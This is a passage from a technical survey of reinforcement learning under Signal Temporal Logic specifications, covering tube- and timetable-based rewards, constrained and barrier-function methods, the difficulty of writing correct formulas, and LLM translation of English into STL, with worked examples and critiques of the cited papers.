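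The optimizer also needs the positions of all regions and obstacles in advance, whereas an agent learning by trial and error can discover an obstacle by hitting it. The optimizer does not use the robot's dynamics, so it can produce a tube that the robot cannot follow. The mountain car, for example, must first move backwards, and a tube that led straight up the hill would penalize that move. Das and colleagues can limit how steeply the edges of a box rise, but this limit does not specify which movements are possible.

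### Three robots in tubes

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the learning method on three systems:

| System | Task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 s, reach another between 33 and 35 s, avoid two obstacles | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart-pole | Swing the pole up within 5 s and keep it up, hold the cart in one region from 10 to 12 s and in another from 18 to 20 s | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
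| Spacecraft | Reach one of two regions between 7 and 8 s and a third between 14 and 15 s, avoid an obstacle | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

The learned policies followed the tubes closely, but the cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues present its recovery as an advantage, because some controllers derived from equations break down mathematically once the state leaves the tube. But the formula required the cart to stay between positions 4 and 5 throughout that interval, and recovering later cannot undo a violation of "always". The run still satisfied the formula if the tube was narrower than this region and the cart stayed inside the region. Jagabathula and colleagues say the policy satisfied the specification, but they do not give the run's robustness.

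They acknowledge that even briefly leaving the tube could cause a collision, and they leave hard safety guarantees to future work. An agent that stays inside a valid tube satisfies the formula, but nothing guarantees that the trained agent will stay inside.

For the spacecraft, the earlier controller needs no training and computes each action in about a microsecond, but its actions can require more torque than the motors can produce. The learned policy stayed within the limit of 700 newton-metres. The earlier method for boxes also requires a fully actuated system, with a separate control for each coordinate. This rules out the cart-pole, where the controller has to balance the pole by pushing only the cart.

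A tube can also exclude routes that satisfy the formula. In the spacecraft task, the formula allows either of two intermediate regions, but a narrow tube leads through only one. If a disturbance pushes the spacecraft towards the other region, it is still rewarded for returning to the planned route.

### Learning many timetables at once

Meng and colleagues delay this choice. Their method, TGPO (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), trains one policy for many possible timetables and picks a timetable at the start of each run.

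TGPO first splits the formula into subgoals, which are regions to reach or stay in, and standing constraints, which are regions to avoid. Each "eventually" gets a variable for the time at which the agent will satisfy it. Take the formula

eventually[5,20] (A and eventually[10,20] B) and always[0,100] (not O)

The first variable can be any step from 5 to 20, and the second any delay from 10 to 20 steps. If they are 12 and 15, the agent must be in A at step 12 and in B at step 27, while avoiding O throughout. "φ until ψ" becomes a subgoal to reach ψ at a chosen time and a requirement to keep φ true until then.

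The policy receives the timetable, the current step, the number of completed subgoals, a flag for the current subgoal and one bit for each standing constraint. The reward at each step depends on the distance to the current subgoal. The agent also gets a bonus of 20 for each completed subgoal and another 20 for completing them all without a violation. Violating a constraint incurs a penalty, and the robustness of the whole run is added to the reward at the end.

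The rules for completing a subgoal differ from the formula in two ways. If the agent is due in A at step 35 but arrives at step 36, the visit satisfies "eventually[0,160] A", but the subgoal stays incomplete for the rest of the run and the distance reward keeps pulling the agent towards A. For a region where the agent must stay, the program checks only the first and last steps, so the agent can leave in between and still get the bonus, although the distance reward and the final robustness discourage leaving.

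### Finding a good timetable

If each visit can happen at any step from 0 to 160, two visits allow 25,921 timetables, as in the earlier example, and five allow about 10¹¹. TGPO searches these timetables using its critic, a neural network that predicts the return for a given starting state and timetable.

The search is a random walk that moves one appointment by one time step and keeps the change if the critic's prediction improves. If the prediction falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d), which helps it escape mediocre timetables. In each round of training, TGPO runs 512 of these walks for 500 steps each. This takes fairly little compute because each step needs only the critic's prediction, not a simulation.

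Early in training, the critic's predictions are unreliable. On the simplest robot, a point moving on a plane, agents trained only on timetables from this search succeeded in 54 per cent of tests, compared with 80 per cent for random timetables. The best version, TGPO*, combines searched timetables, random ones and ones that have already scored well, and reached 89 per cent.

Meng and colleagues plotted the critic's predictions for a four-legged robot that had to visit two regions in either order. The critic gave low values to timetables with a visit in the first 40 steps, when the robot could not have arrived yet, and to those with two visits close together. The good timetables formed two groups, one for each order. The same policy could follow either order, whereas a tube would have fixed the order before training.

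### TGPO against other methods

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated robots with ten formulas each and trained every agent with seven random seeds. Episodes lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the four-legged robot. That robot already had a trained walking policy, so the agent only had to choose where it should walk.

On the moving point, TGPO* succeeded in 87.5 per cent of tests. The best competitor, with 84.1 per cent, was a version of the τ-MDP that stores the whole run and receives its robustness at the end. The difference was much larger on the harder robots. TGPO* reached 86.5 per cent on a quadrotor and 61.6 per cent on the four-legged robot, while most competitors stayed below 10 per cent. The comparison favoured the competitors, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had only one attempt.

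On the two simplest robots, most competitors did well on formulas with two layers of timed operators but struggled with the group labelled "multi-layer". Meng and colleagues also varied the task length from 50 to 1,000 steps, using the two-layer formulas and the moving point. TGPO's success rate stayed high, while agents with stored histories, flags or recurrent networks did much worse on long tasks. Two other methods also held up, one that improves a policy by testing random variations of it and one that follows the gradient of the robustness through a model of the robot.

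Another experiment on the moving point shows how much the clock can replace. All three agents received the same reward, without the bonus for each completed subgoal:

| Information added to the state | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Time | 47.5% |
| Time and progress flags | 84.6% |

Time alone was not enough for TGPO because its reward depends on which subgoals the agent has completed. It is enough for the tube method, whose reward depends only on the current state and the time.

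The reward mattered just as much. TGPO succeeded in 11.7 per cent of tests when it had the full state but received only the final robustness as its reward. This is hard to reconcile with the τ-MDP version's 84.1 per cent, because that version also received only the final robustness. The τ-MDP version's ten attempts may explain part of the difference.

TGPO needs neither a tube nor a model of the dynamics, but its agent has to train on many timetables, including some that are impossible. If each of the 512 parallel simulations ran one episode per training round, the moving-point agent trained on about 51 million steps and the quadrotor agent on about 205 million. On fast simulators, training runs took 5 to 90 minutes across all the methods. A physical robot making ten moves per second would need about two months to complete 51 million steps.

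### How much of STL the tests cover

Jagabathula and colleagues claim to cover the full class of STL formulas, and Meng and colleagues describe TGPO as a method for general STL tasks. The tests with learning agents were narrower:

| Method | Formulas covered in principle | Nested timed operators tested |
|---|---|---|
| Funnels | single timed operators and "eventually always", joined by "and" | none |
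| Tubes | all of STL | none |
| TGPO | all except "or" and "always eventually" | up to four levels |

The three formulas in the tube experiments contain no "until" and no nested timed operators, and all fit the fragment that funnels cover. Das and colleagues did build a tube, in about a minute, for a nested formula that required a robot to alternate between two regions. But the controller that followed that tube was derived from equations rather than learned, so learning in tubes for nested formulas remains untested.

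TGPO has the strongest evidence for nesting, although two of its five "multi-layer" formulas for the moving point contain no nested timed operators. It also leaves out the charging task, which has the form "always eventually". Meng and colleagues suggest using a separate time variable for each moment at which the inner requirement starts. The charging task would need 46 variables, one for each minute from 0 to 45, but Meng and colleagues tested TGPO with at most five.

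Fixed timetables are also a poor fit for tasks that depend on events the agent cannot predict. Suppose a robot has to answer every call within five minutes:

always[0,55] (call implies eventually[0,5] answer)

If the call times are unknown, a timetable fixed in advance can satisfy this formula only by sending the robot to answer every few minutes, even when nobody has called. An agent with a flag that marks open calls can wait until one arrives. The reward machines of Bozkurt and colleagues provide this kind of memory for formulas nested to any depth, but their state grows with the number of open deadlines.

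## Using the formula as a constraint beside another reward

So far, the agent's main goal has been to complete the task, but designers often want something else as well. The charging robot should use little energy, and a delivery drone with time to spare could monitor traffic.

Combining task completion and energy use in a single reward brings back the problem of choosing weights, because the designer has to decide how much energy a completed task is worth. It is often easier to set a requirement, such as "complete the task in at least 90 per cent of runs", and let the agent save energy while meeting it.

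### The multiplier

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second expected sum that has to stay above (or below) a threshold. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, P(π) the probability that it satisfies the formula and p the required probability, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to P(π) ≥ p

P(π) is an expected sum too, because the agent can receive a separate reward of 1 at the end of each successful run.

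The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π, κ) = J(π) + κ (P(π) − p)

The multiplier κ ≥ 0 is the weight L gives to satisfying the formula. For a fixed κ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm raises κ while the policy misses the requirement and lowers it while the policy exceeds it.

Suppose the charging robot has two policies. The hasty one uses 4 units of energy per run and completes the task half the time, and the careful one uses 10 units and always completes it. The required probability is 0.9, and J is minus the energy:

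| Policy | Energy | Satisfaction probability | L with κ = 5 | L with κ = 12 | L with κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 4 | 0.5 | −6 | −8.8 | −12 |
| Careful | 10 | 1 | −9.5 | −8.8 | −8 |

The agent uses the hasty policy when κ is below 12 and the careful policy when κ is above 12. The hasty policy falls short of the requirement by 0.4 and the careful one exceeds it by 0.1, so κ rises four times as fast under the hasty policy as it falls under the careful one. As a result, κ ends up hovering around 12, and the agent uses the careful policy about four times as often as the hasty one.

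The solution is a mixture of the careful and hasty policies. A robot that picks the careful policy with probability 0.8 and the hasty one otherwise completes the task in 90 per cent of runs and uses 8.8 units on average, compared with 10 for the careful policy alone. The algorithm has to return the mixture, because if it returns only its latest policy, the designer may get the hasty one, depending on when the algorithm stops.

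### Four different promises

When a paper says that an agent learns "under an STL constraint", it can mean any of the following:

- on average, the agent collects enough of a reward derived from the formula
- after training, the agent satisfies the formula with at least a set probability
- the agent also does so in every training episode
- the agent satisfies the formula on every run

A policy can keep one of these promises and break the next.

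### A set probability after training

Kalagarla and colleagues minimize a robot's movement costs while requiring it to satisfy the formula with at least a given probability. Their formulas again have one outer timed operator and one layer of timed operators inside it. The agent's state consists of its cell, the flags, and the variable that records success so far. That variable has three values because it can also be "too early to tell". For a patrol of two regions on a 16-cell grid, with four values per flag, this gives 16 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 states.

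In each round, the algorithm uses Q-learning to find a policy for the current multiplier. It then simulates 5,000 runs to estimate the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the robot takes each action in each state at each time step. After the last round, it averages these frequencies across rounds and turns them into a randomized policy. For example, if the robot was in a certain state at step 3 in 10 per cent of all runs and moved left from there in 6 per cent of all runs, the final policy moves left there with probability 0.6. Costs and satisfaction probabilities are sums over the frequencies, so the final policy's cost and satisfaction probability equal their averages over all rounds, up to estimation errors.

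Resting costs nothing, a straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs 2. Kalagarla and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 runs and used the true slip probabilities to compute the lowest possible cost:

| Task | Required probability | Measured probability | Mean cost | Reported lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region and stay | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach a corner region and stay | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
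| Patrol | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

The shortfall of 0.003 in the second row is within the sampling error of the test.

The lowest cost in the first row cannot be right if resting is free. A robot could follow the best policy for a required probability of 0.9 in five of every nine runs and rest throughout the other four. It would succeed in half of all runs at a mean cost of 5/9 × 7.494, or about 4.16. The learned policy would then be further from the optimum than the table suggests. This solution also shows that a robot can meet a required probability without attempting the task in almost half of its runs.

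The theorem guarantees the required probability only within a tolerance. Part of this tolerance is 2C(H + 1)/B, where C is the largest cost of one action, H + 1 is the number of steps and B is the upper limit on the multiplier. For the first task this is 40/B, so B must be at least 4,000 to keep it at or below 0.01. But the theorem's bound on the cost includes the error in the estimated frequencies multiplied by roughly B. With 5,000 runs, a frequency near one half has a typical error of 0.007, and 4,000 × 0.007 = 28, which is more than the largest possible cost of a whole run. The theorem therefore guarantees little with this many samples, and the measured results are better evidence.

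The main cost is in samples, because every round trains and tests another policy. The method also needs a finite number of states.

### A sufficient average

In *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, Junya Ikemoto and Toshimitsu Ushio extend the approach to real-valued states and actions. A simulated wheeled robot has to save fuel and stay within its working area while doing one of two tasks. The patrol task is to visit two regions within every stretch of 100 steps, for 1,000 steps. The other is to reach either region within 450 steps and stay there for 50.

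The constraint applies to the expected discounted sum of the exponential rewards from the τ-MDP, not to the satisfaction probability. This sum must reach a threshold that the designer chooses. In the patrol task, each violating window gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the threshold is −40.

A robot can meet this threshold and still fail the task. The program fills the initial history with copies of the starting position, so each step gives −1 until the robot has visited both regions. Suppose this takes 45 steps, for a discounted total of about −36.4. The robot then patrols perfectly but later stops, so that every window from step 500 onwards fails. After discounting, these 500 failures add only about −0.7, which brings the total to about −37, still above the threshold.

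The opposite can happen in the other task, where each successful window gives 1 and the threshold is 35. A robot that completes its first stay at step 300 and never leaves satisfies the formula, but its discounted sum is about 4. To reach 35, it would have to finish its first stay by about step 100 and then remain there.

Ikemoto and Ushio measured success rates separately and found that they rose along with the STL reward. They also tested what happens without individual parts of the method, using ten random seeds for each variant:

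| Part left out | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed history | Patrol | The STL reward did not improve |
| Pre-training | Patrol | The agent approached the threshold only slowly |
| Pre-training | Reach and stay | The STL reward remained far below the threshold |
| Double critic | Patrol | The STL reward got worse once fuel began to count |

The compression replaces the last 100 states with flags, which reduces the neural network's input from 300 numbers to 5: the robot's two coordinates, its angle and one flag for each region. It works best when the time windows of all subformulas end at the same step. Otherwise the input must also include some of the most recent states.

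The agent pre-trains for the first 300,000 of its 600,000 steps, during which it ignores fuel. Without this phase, the agent in the reach-and-stay task learned to save fuel instead of completing the task. A higher multiplier can't help an agent that has never succeeded, because it multiplies a reward of zero.

The method has one critic for fuel and one for the formula, whereas standard methods keep two copies of each to counter overestimates. Overestimates may matter more than usual here because the multiplier also depends on the formula's critic. If that critic overestimates the STL reward, the algorithm lowers the weight on satisfying the formula too early.

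### A set probability during training

An agent that meets its constraint after training may have failed thousands of times during training. Those failures are harmless in a simulator, but not if the agent learns while making real deliveries. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) aim to have the agent satisfy its formula with a set probability in every episode, including the first.

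They use Time Window Temporal Logic instead of STL. Like STL, it has explicit deadlines, but its formulas contain true-or-false propositions instead of inequalities on real-valued signals. In their example, a drone has to pick up a parcel within 20 steps, deliver it to one of two places within another 20 and return to base within another 20. It collects rewards for monitoring certain cells along the way. The guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the formula, in which the drone completes all three legs in order within the episode's 62 steps, so a pick-up at step 35 can still count.

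An automaton tracks the drone's progress. The agent does not need to know exact transition probabilities, but for every action it must know which outcomes are possible and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose the drone needs at least d steps to finish and has k left. A slip wastes one step and sets the drone back by at most one more, so the drone can afford m slips, where m is (k − d)/2 rounded down. If it takes the shortest route, its probability of finishing is at least

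(1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^(k−1) + … + C(k, m) ε^m (1 − ε)^(k−m)

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the k steps.

Before each move, the agent rules out any action whose worst outcome would push this bound below the required probability. Suppose ε is 0.1, the required probability is 0.7, and the drone is 3 steps from finishing with 7 left. At worst, its next move leaves it 4 steps away with 6 left. It could still finish in time after one slip, and the bound is 0.886, so it may monitor a cell. If it had 6 steps left instead of 7, the worst outcome would leave it 4 steps away with 5 left. It could not slip even once and still finish in time, and the bound would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it would have to take the shortest route.

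With a required probability of 0.7, the drone completed its deliveries in 85.3 per cent of 400,000 training episodes. An ordinary Q-learning agent rewarded only for completing the deliveries succeeded 35.8 per cent of the time during its training. Computing time rose from 200 to 537 seconds.

Caution also costs reward. In further tests, the true slip probability was always 0.1, but the agent assumed different values. Each cell shows the share of successful episodes and the average reward in the last 5,000 episodes:

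| Assumed slip probability | Required 0.5 | Required 0.6 | Required 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.1%, 205.8 | 69.0%, 195.9 | 83.9%, 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, 175.4 | 90.2%, 176.7 | 95.5%, 155.5 |
| 0.2 | 93.6%, 141.6 | 98.1%, 144.1 | 99.0%, 130.6 |

All nine success rates exceed the requirement, but the proof of the guarantee has a gap. It groups runs by when the drone made its last free choice and treats every group as succeeding with the required probability. But the drone gets another free choice only if its forced moves go well, so the runs without another one are disproportionately ones where those moves went badly.

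This example, which is not in the paper, shows the effect. A drone starts at the end of a corridor, eight cells from its goal, and has ten steps to get there. Each move towards the goal fails with probability 0.1. A failed move sets the drone back one cell, or leaves it in place if it is at the end wall. Moves away from the goal always succeed. The required probability is 0.7, and the bound at the start is 0.736, so the theorem applies.

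If the first six moves succeed, the drone is two cells from the goal with four steps left. It may choose freely, because even from three cells away with three steps left it would reach the goal with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. If the cell behind it offers a reward, it steps back and uses up its only spare move. This removes the safety margin from runs that began well without helping the others, and the drone reaches the goal in only about 63 per cent of all runs. The success rates in the experiments were probably higher than required because the agent assumes the worst outcome of every free choice.

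### Satisfaction on every run

If a move can fail at random, an agent usually cannot guarantee success every time. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, therefore assume that the system has no randomness apart from its starting state and that its equations are known. These must have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

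where x is the state and u the control. Their method uses control barrier functions. A barrier function b(x, t) is positive while the system is on schedule, and the controller may choose only controls for which

db/dt + pb ≥ 0

with a positive constant p. The closer b gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot on a line starts at position 1, controls its speed u directly and must reach position 5 within 4 seconds. The designer can use a lower bound on its position that starts at 0 and rises by 1.25 per second, which puts it at 5 on the deadline. The barrier function is the robot's lead over this bound, b = x − 1.25t. With p = 1, the condition becomes

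u ≥ 1.25 − b

At the start the lead is 1, so the robot must move at 0.25 or faster. If its lead shrinks to zero, it must move at 1.25. The rising bound resembles a funnel, but it restricts the robot's actions, whereas a funnel only changes the reward.

BarrierNet is a final layer that enforces such conditions on the output of a neural network. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, it picks the permitted control closest to the network's output. At the start, for example, it changes a speed of 0 to 0.25 and leaves a speed of 2 unchanged. This correction is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Its result is differentiable, so training can follow the gradient of a smoothed robustness back through the known equations and the correction to the network's weights. Training also adjusts p and the shape of the rising bound, which earlier barrier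 methods for STL left to the designer.

In a simulation, a robot had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between seconds 2 and 5 while avoiding two obstacles. With BarrierNet, the mean robustness was positive from the first training iteration. The same network without the final layer needed about 150 iterations to reach positive mean robustness and finished with a lower score. Barrier functions with random, untrained parameters also satisfied the formula, but the robot barely touched the second region.

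The method covers a small part of STL. It excludes "until", "or" and nested timed operators, and the regions to reach must be circular. Liu and colleagues also assume that some satisfying control exists from every starting point, but this does not ensure that BarrierNet always has a permitted control to choose. For example, if the robot on the line has a top speed of 1, it can reach position 5 exactly on time by driving at full speed throughout. But its lead over the rising bound still shrinks, and after 3 seconds the condition requires more than the robot can do. The simulation avoided this problem because it did not limit acceleration. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses feasibility.

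Conflicts between requirements can also leave BarrierNet with no permitted control. The construction ensures that the areas allowed by any two requirements overlap, but three areas can overlap in pairs without all sharing a common point.

The proof applies to continuous time, but the program computes a new control only every 0.1 seconds. Even when a permitted control always exists, the proof therefore doesn't cover the behaviour between updates, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. The guarantee also depends on the equations being exact, so a gust of wind or a slipping wheel can invalidate it.

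## The work of writing the formula

Every learning method so far starts from a finished formula, so someone first has to turn "stay charged and keep away from the stairs" into inequalities and time limits. Any guarantee the method offers applies to that formula, not to what the designer intended.

### What the designer has to supply

For the charging robot, the designer has to make these decisions:

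| Decision | Charging robot |
|---|---|
| Quantities to measure | distance to the charger, distance to the stairwell |
| Thresholds | within 0.5 metres of the charger, at least 0.5 metres from the stairwell |
| Time bounds | at most 15 minutes between charges, for one hour |
| A common scale | how a margin at the charger compares with a margin at the stairwell |
| Settings of the learning method | for example β in the τ-MDP, or the assumed noise in a reward machine |

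The quantities are hardest to choose when no sensor measures what the designer cares about. "Carry the tray gently" might become a limit on acceleration, but a robot can stay under that limit and still tilt the tray slowly until a cup slides off.

Thresholds have to suit the robot. Bozkurt and colleagues used the same formula in five simulated environments, but first multiplied the signal by a scaling factor chosen separately for each. A threshold of 3 therefore stands for a different distance in each environment, and choosing the factor amounts to choosing the threshold.

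Requirements need a common scale because the choice of units can decide which one sets the score. For example, the cart-pole formula of Kapoor and colleagues limits position to 0.1 and angle to 12 degrees, or about 0.209 radians. If position is measured in metres and angle in radians, the two margins are 0.1 − |x| and 0.209 − |θ|. When the cart is in the centre, the pole can then lean by up to 6.3 degrees before its angle affects the score.

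Now suppose that the cart is 5 centimetres off centre and the pole leans by 9 degrees:

| How the margins are measured | Position margin | Angle margin | Score | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.05 | position |
| Metres and degrees | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 | position |
| Each as a share of its limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | angle |

Dividing each margin by its positive limit preserves the margin's sign, so the formula still holds in the same cases, but it changes what the agent tries to improve. By dividing this way, the designer treats using up half the allowed distance as equally bad as using up half the allowed angle. This may be wrong if the pole falls much faster than the cart drifts.

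### Satisfying a formula by avoiding its trigger

Many requirements have the form "whenever A happens, do B in time". In the full task of Bozkurt and colleagues, the agent has to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target region:

always ((x ≥ 3 or x ≤ −3) implies eventually[0,30] (−2 ≤ x ≤ 2))

"A implies B" is short for "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. An agent that never visits a target therefore satisfies this clause.

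Robustness even favours such an agent. The next table compares an agent that stays at 0 with one that visits both targets, turns round at 4.5 and −4.5, and is never more than 30 steps away from its next pass through 0. The visit clause requires the agent to reach x ≥ 3 and afterwards x ≤ −3, and the safety clause keeps it between −6 and 6:

| Run | Return clause | Visit clause | Safety clause | Whole formula |
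|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Visits both targets | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent scores 3 on the return clause by doing nothing and 2 by doing the task, so training on that clause alone would teach it to stay put. Adding the visit clause fixes this, because an agent that stays at 0 then violates the whole formula by 3.

Kapoor and colleagues present temporal logic as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. The return clause shows that an agent can exploit a formula in the same way if the designer omits a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down.

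The charging robot could have the same problem. "Whenever the battery is below 20 per cent, reach the charger within 10 minutes" holds for a robot that never drives far enough to drain its battery. The designer has to add a clause that requires the inspection rounds. This isn't necessary if the agent can't influence the trigger, as with incoming calls. In either case, counting how often the trigger occurs in test runs is useful, because a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent means little if the trigger never occurs.

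### How well people judge formulas

A designer has to think about everything a formula allows in order to notice a missing clause. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people do this. Thirteen of them were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide between three answers:

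- every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game
- some plans that satisfy it lose
- no plan can satisfy it

On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The specification guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so a person who always answered that it did could expect to get 50 per cent.

Most participants leaned towards that answer. When the specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one winning plan and didn't consider the others the specification allowed. Someone who checks the return clause this way would picture an agent that visits a target and comes back, but miss the one that stays at 0.

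Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main cause. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The length and depth of the specifications, which had between 17 and 49 symbols, had no significant effect either. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

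The participants were all new to this kind of task, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that engineers checking a real robot would do equally badly. The task was also harder than deciding whether one particular run satisfies a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers did that easier task with LTL. Those participants were more accurate, but they too found violations harder to recognize.

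Researchers often claim that temporal logic makes a system easy for people to understand, but they rarely test this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret the formulas.

Specialists make mistakes too. The August 2026 preprint by Bozkurt and colleagues describes the central region as the positions between −2 and 2, but it prints the two predicates as

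x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0

The first predicate requires x to be at least 2 and the second requires it to be at most −2, so no position satisfies both. The intended predicates must be 2 − x ≥ 0 and x + 2 ≥ 0. The trained agents satisfied the full formula in all or nearly all tests, so the program presumably used the correct predicates. The preprint also defines the robustness of "and" as a maximum, when it should be a minimum. Several of the papers described earlier contain similar errors.

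### Taking the numbers from examples

Instead of writing a formula, a person can sort recorded signals into good and bad ones and let a program find a formula that separates them. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) calls this task STL inference.

In the simplest case, the program only fills in the numbers. Suppose the template is "eventually[0,b] charger", and the robot reaches the charger after 9, 12 and 13 minutes in three good runs and after 18 and 25 minutes in two bad ones. Any b from 13 up to just under 18 separates the two groups. The designer's intended 15 minutes is just one of these values, and only more examples would narrow the range.

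Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, take the structure of the formula from a video and its numbers from a robot. They give a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, a video of a person or an animal doing the task. The model lists the events in the video and their order, using a fixed vocabulary with entries such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If the vocabulary lacks an important concept, the model has to report the gap instead of inventing a new predicate. It then turns the list into formulas with blanks for the numbers. For a robot that pushes a cube, one of the seven formulas was

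eventually[0,H] (toward goal and eventually[0,h₁] (at goal and eventually[0,h₂] still))

Atasever and colleagues fit the thresholds and time limits to 70 per cent of the robot's successful runs, and use the other 30 per cent to discard formulas that don't match successful behaviour.

They trained agents on rewards derived from the remaining formulas and compared them with two alternatives on four manipulation tasks. One was the reward that came with each task. The other was Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward program directly:

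| Source of the reward | Succeeded at some point | Still successful at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Video2STL | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| The task's own reward | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Text2Reward | 65.0% | 42.3% |

People still have to write the vocabulary and define a measurable margin for every word in it. They also need successful runs, so someone must already have a way to make the robot do the task. A filter that uses only successful runs cannot detect a formula so weak that failed runs satisfy it too. A time limit fitted to the recorded runs reflects how fast those runs were, which may differ from how fast the task needs to be done.

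In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user still writes the formulas, and the program uses robustness to rank the demonstrations and derive a reward from them. This makes imperfect demonstrations useful. If one breaks a safety rule, the program penalizes only the states where that happened. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) report that a later version of the method needs far fewer demonstrations in simulated robot-arm tasks.

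### Choosing the weights

The 2021 method combines several formulas into one reward by weighting them. The user draws a graph showing which formulas take priority over others. Each formula's raw weight is the total number of formulas minus the number that come before it in the graph, and a softmax function converts these raw weights into shares. If three formulas form a chain, their raw weights are 3, 2 and 1, and their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

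The user only has to put the formulas in order, but each formula in the chain counts about 2.7 times as much as the next, whatever the task. To bring the margins to similar scales, Puranic and colleagues suggest functions such as tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The choice of unit still matters. A margin of 0.3 metres becomes 0.29, while the same margin expressed as 30 centimetres becomes practically 1.

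Weights can also come from preferences. A person who cannot put a number on a weight may still be able to tell which of two runs is better. Suppose two cart-pole runs have these margins, each as a share of its limit:

| | Position margin | Angle margin | Score, equal weights | Score, position margin doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Run B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

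With equal weights, run A scores higher. If the person prefers run B, the program has to multiply the position margin by more than 1.25. This makes position matter less, because a larger number is less likely to be the minimum. Each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights. As long as all weights are positive, a run that violates the formula can never score higher than one that satisfies it with a positive margin, which limits the harm from a mistaken preference. But the person has to watch many pairs of runs, and these comparisons can't help them find a clause that is missing from the formula.

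### Translating English into STL

If a program could translate English into STL, the designer would not need the notation. Early translators into temporal logic accepted only restricted forms of English. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common approach and outperform earlier neural networks.

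Translation into STL involves arithmetic as well as grammar. In an example from *ReasonSTL* by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" have to become seconds, metres and metres per second:

eventually[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

Ye and colleagues trained a small language model to use tools for such conversions. They compared it with general-purpose models on their own benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, 73 per cent of which require some calculation. A formula counted as an exact match if it had the same structure, predicates and numbers as the reference, apart from the order of parts joined by "and" or "or" and small numerical differences. People also judged 100 of the English translations by their meaning, and a separate test used about 200 requirements that people had written without templates:

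| Translator | Exact match, English | Correct according to people, English | Exact match, hand-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | not reported | not reported |

ReasonSTL has a clear lead under exact matching, but the human judges rated it level with Claude-Opus-4.7. This suggests that many of the general-purpose models' apparent errors were harmless differences in naming or form. By either measure, about half of ReasonSTL's formulas were wrong. Arithmetic was not the main cause, since ReasonSTL matched the reference in only 56 per cent of cases even when Ye and colleagues ignored all numbers and predicates and compared only the structure.

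A year earlier, *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results. Its system retrieves similar translated examples, which GPT-4 uses to revise a first draft of the formula. In a strict comparison of symbols, the system scored 55.9 per cent on the paper's own dataset and 45.4 per cent on an older one, DeepSTL. Five human judges rated 62.4 and 54.6 per cent of the formulas as correct, respectively.

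A higher score may only mean that the test is easy. A version of ReasonSTL without tools reached 81.4 per cent on DeepSTL, but that dataset's 120,000 sentences come from a fixed grammar and use only 265 different words.

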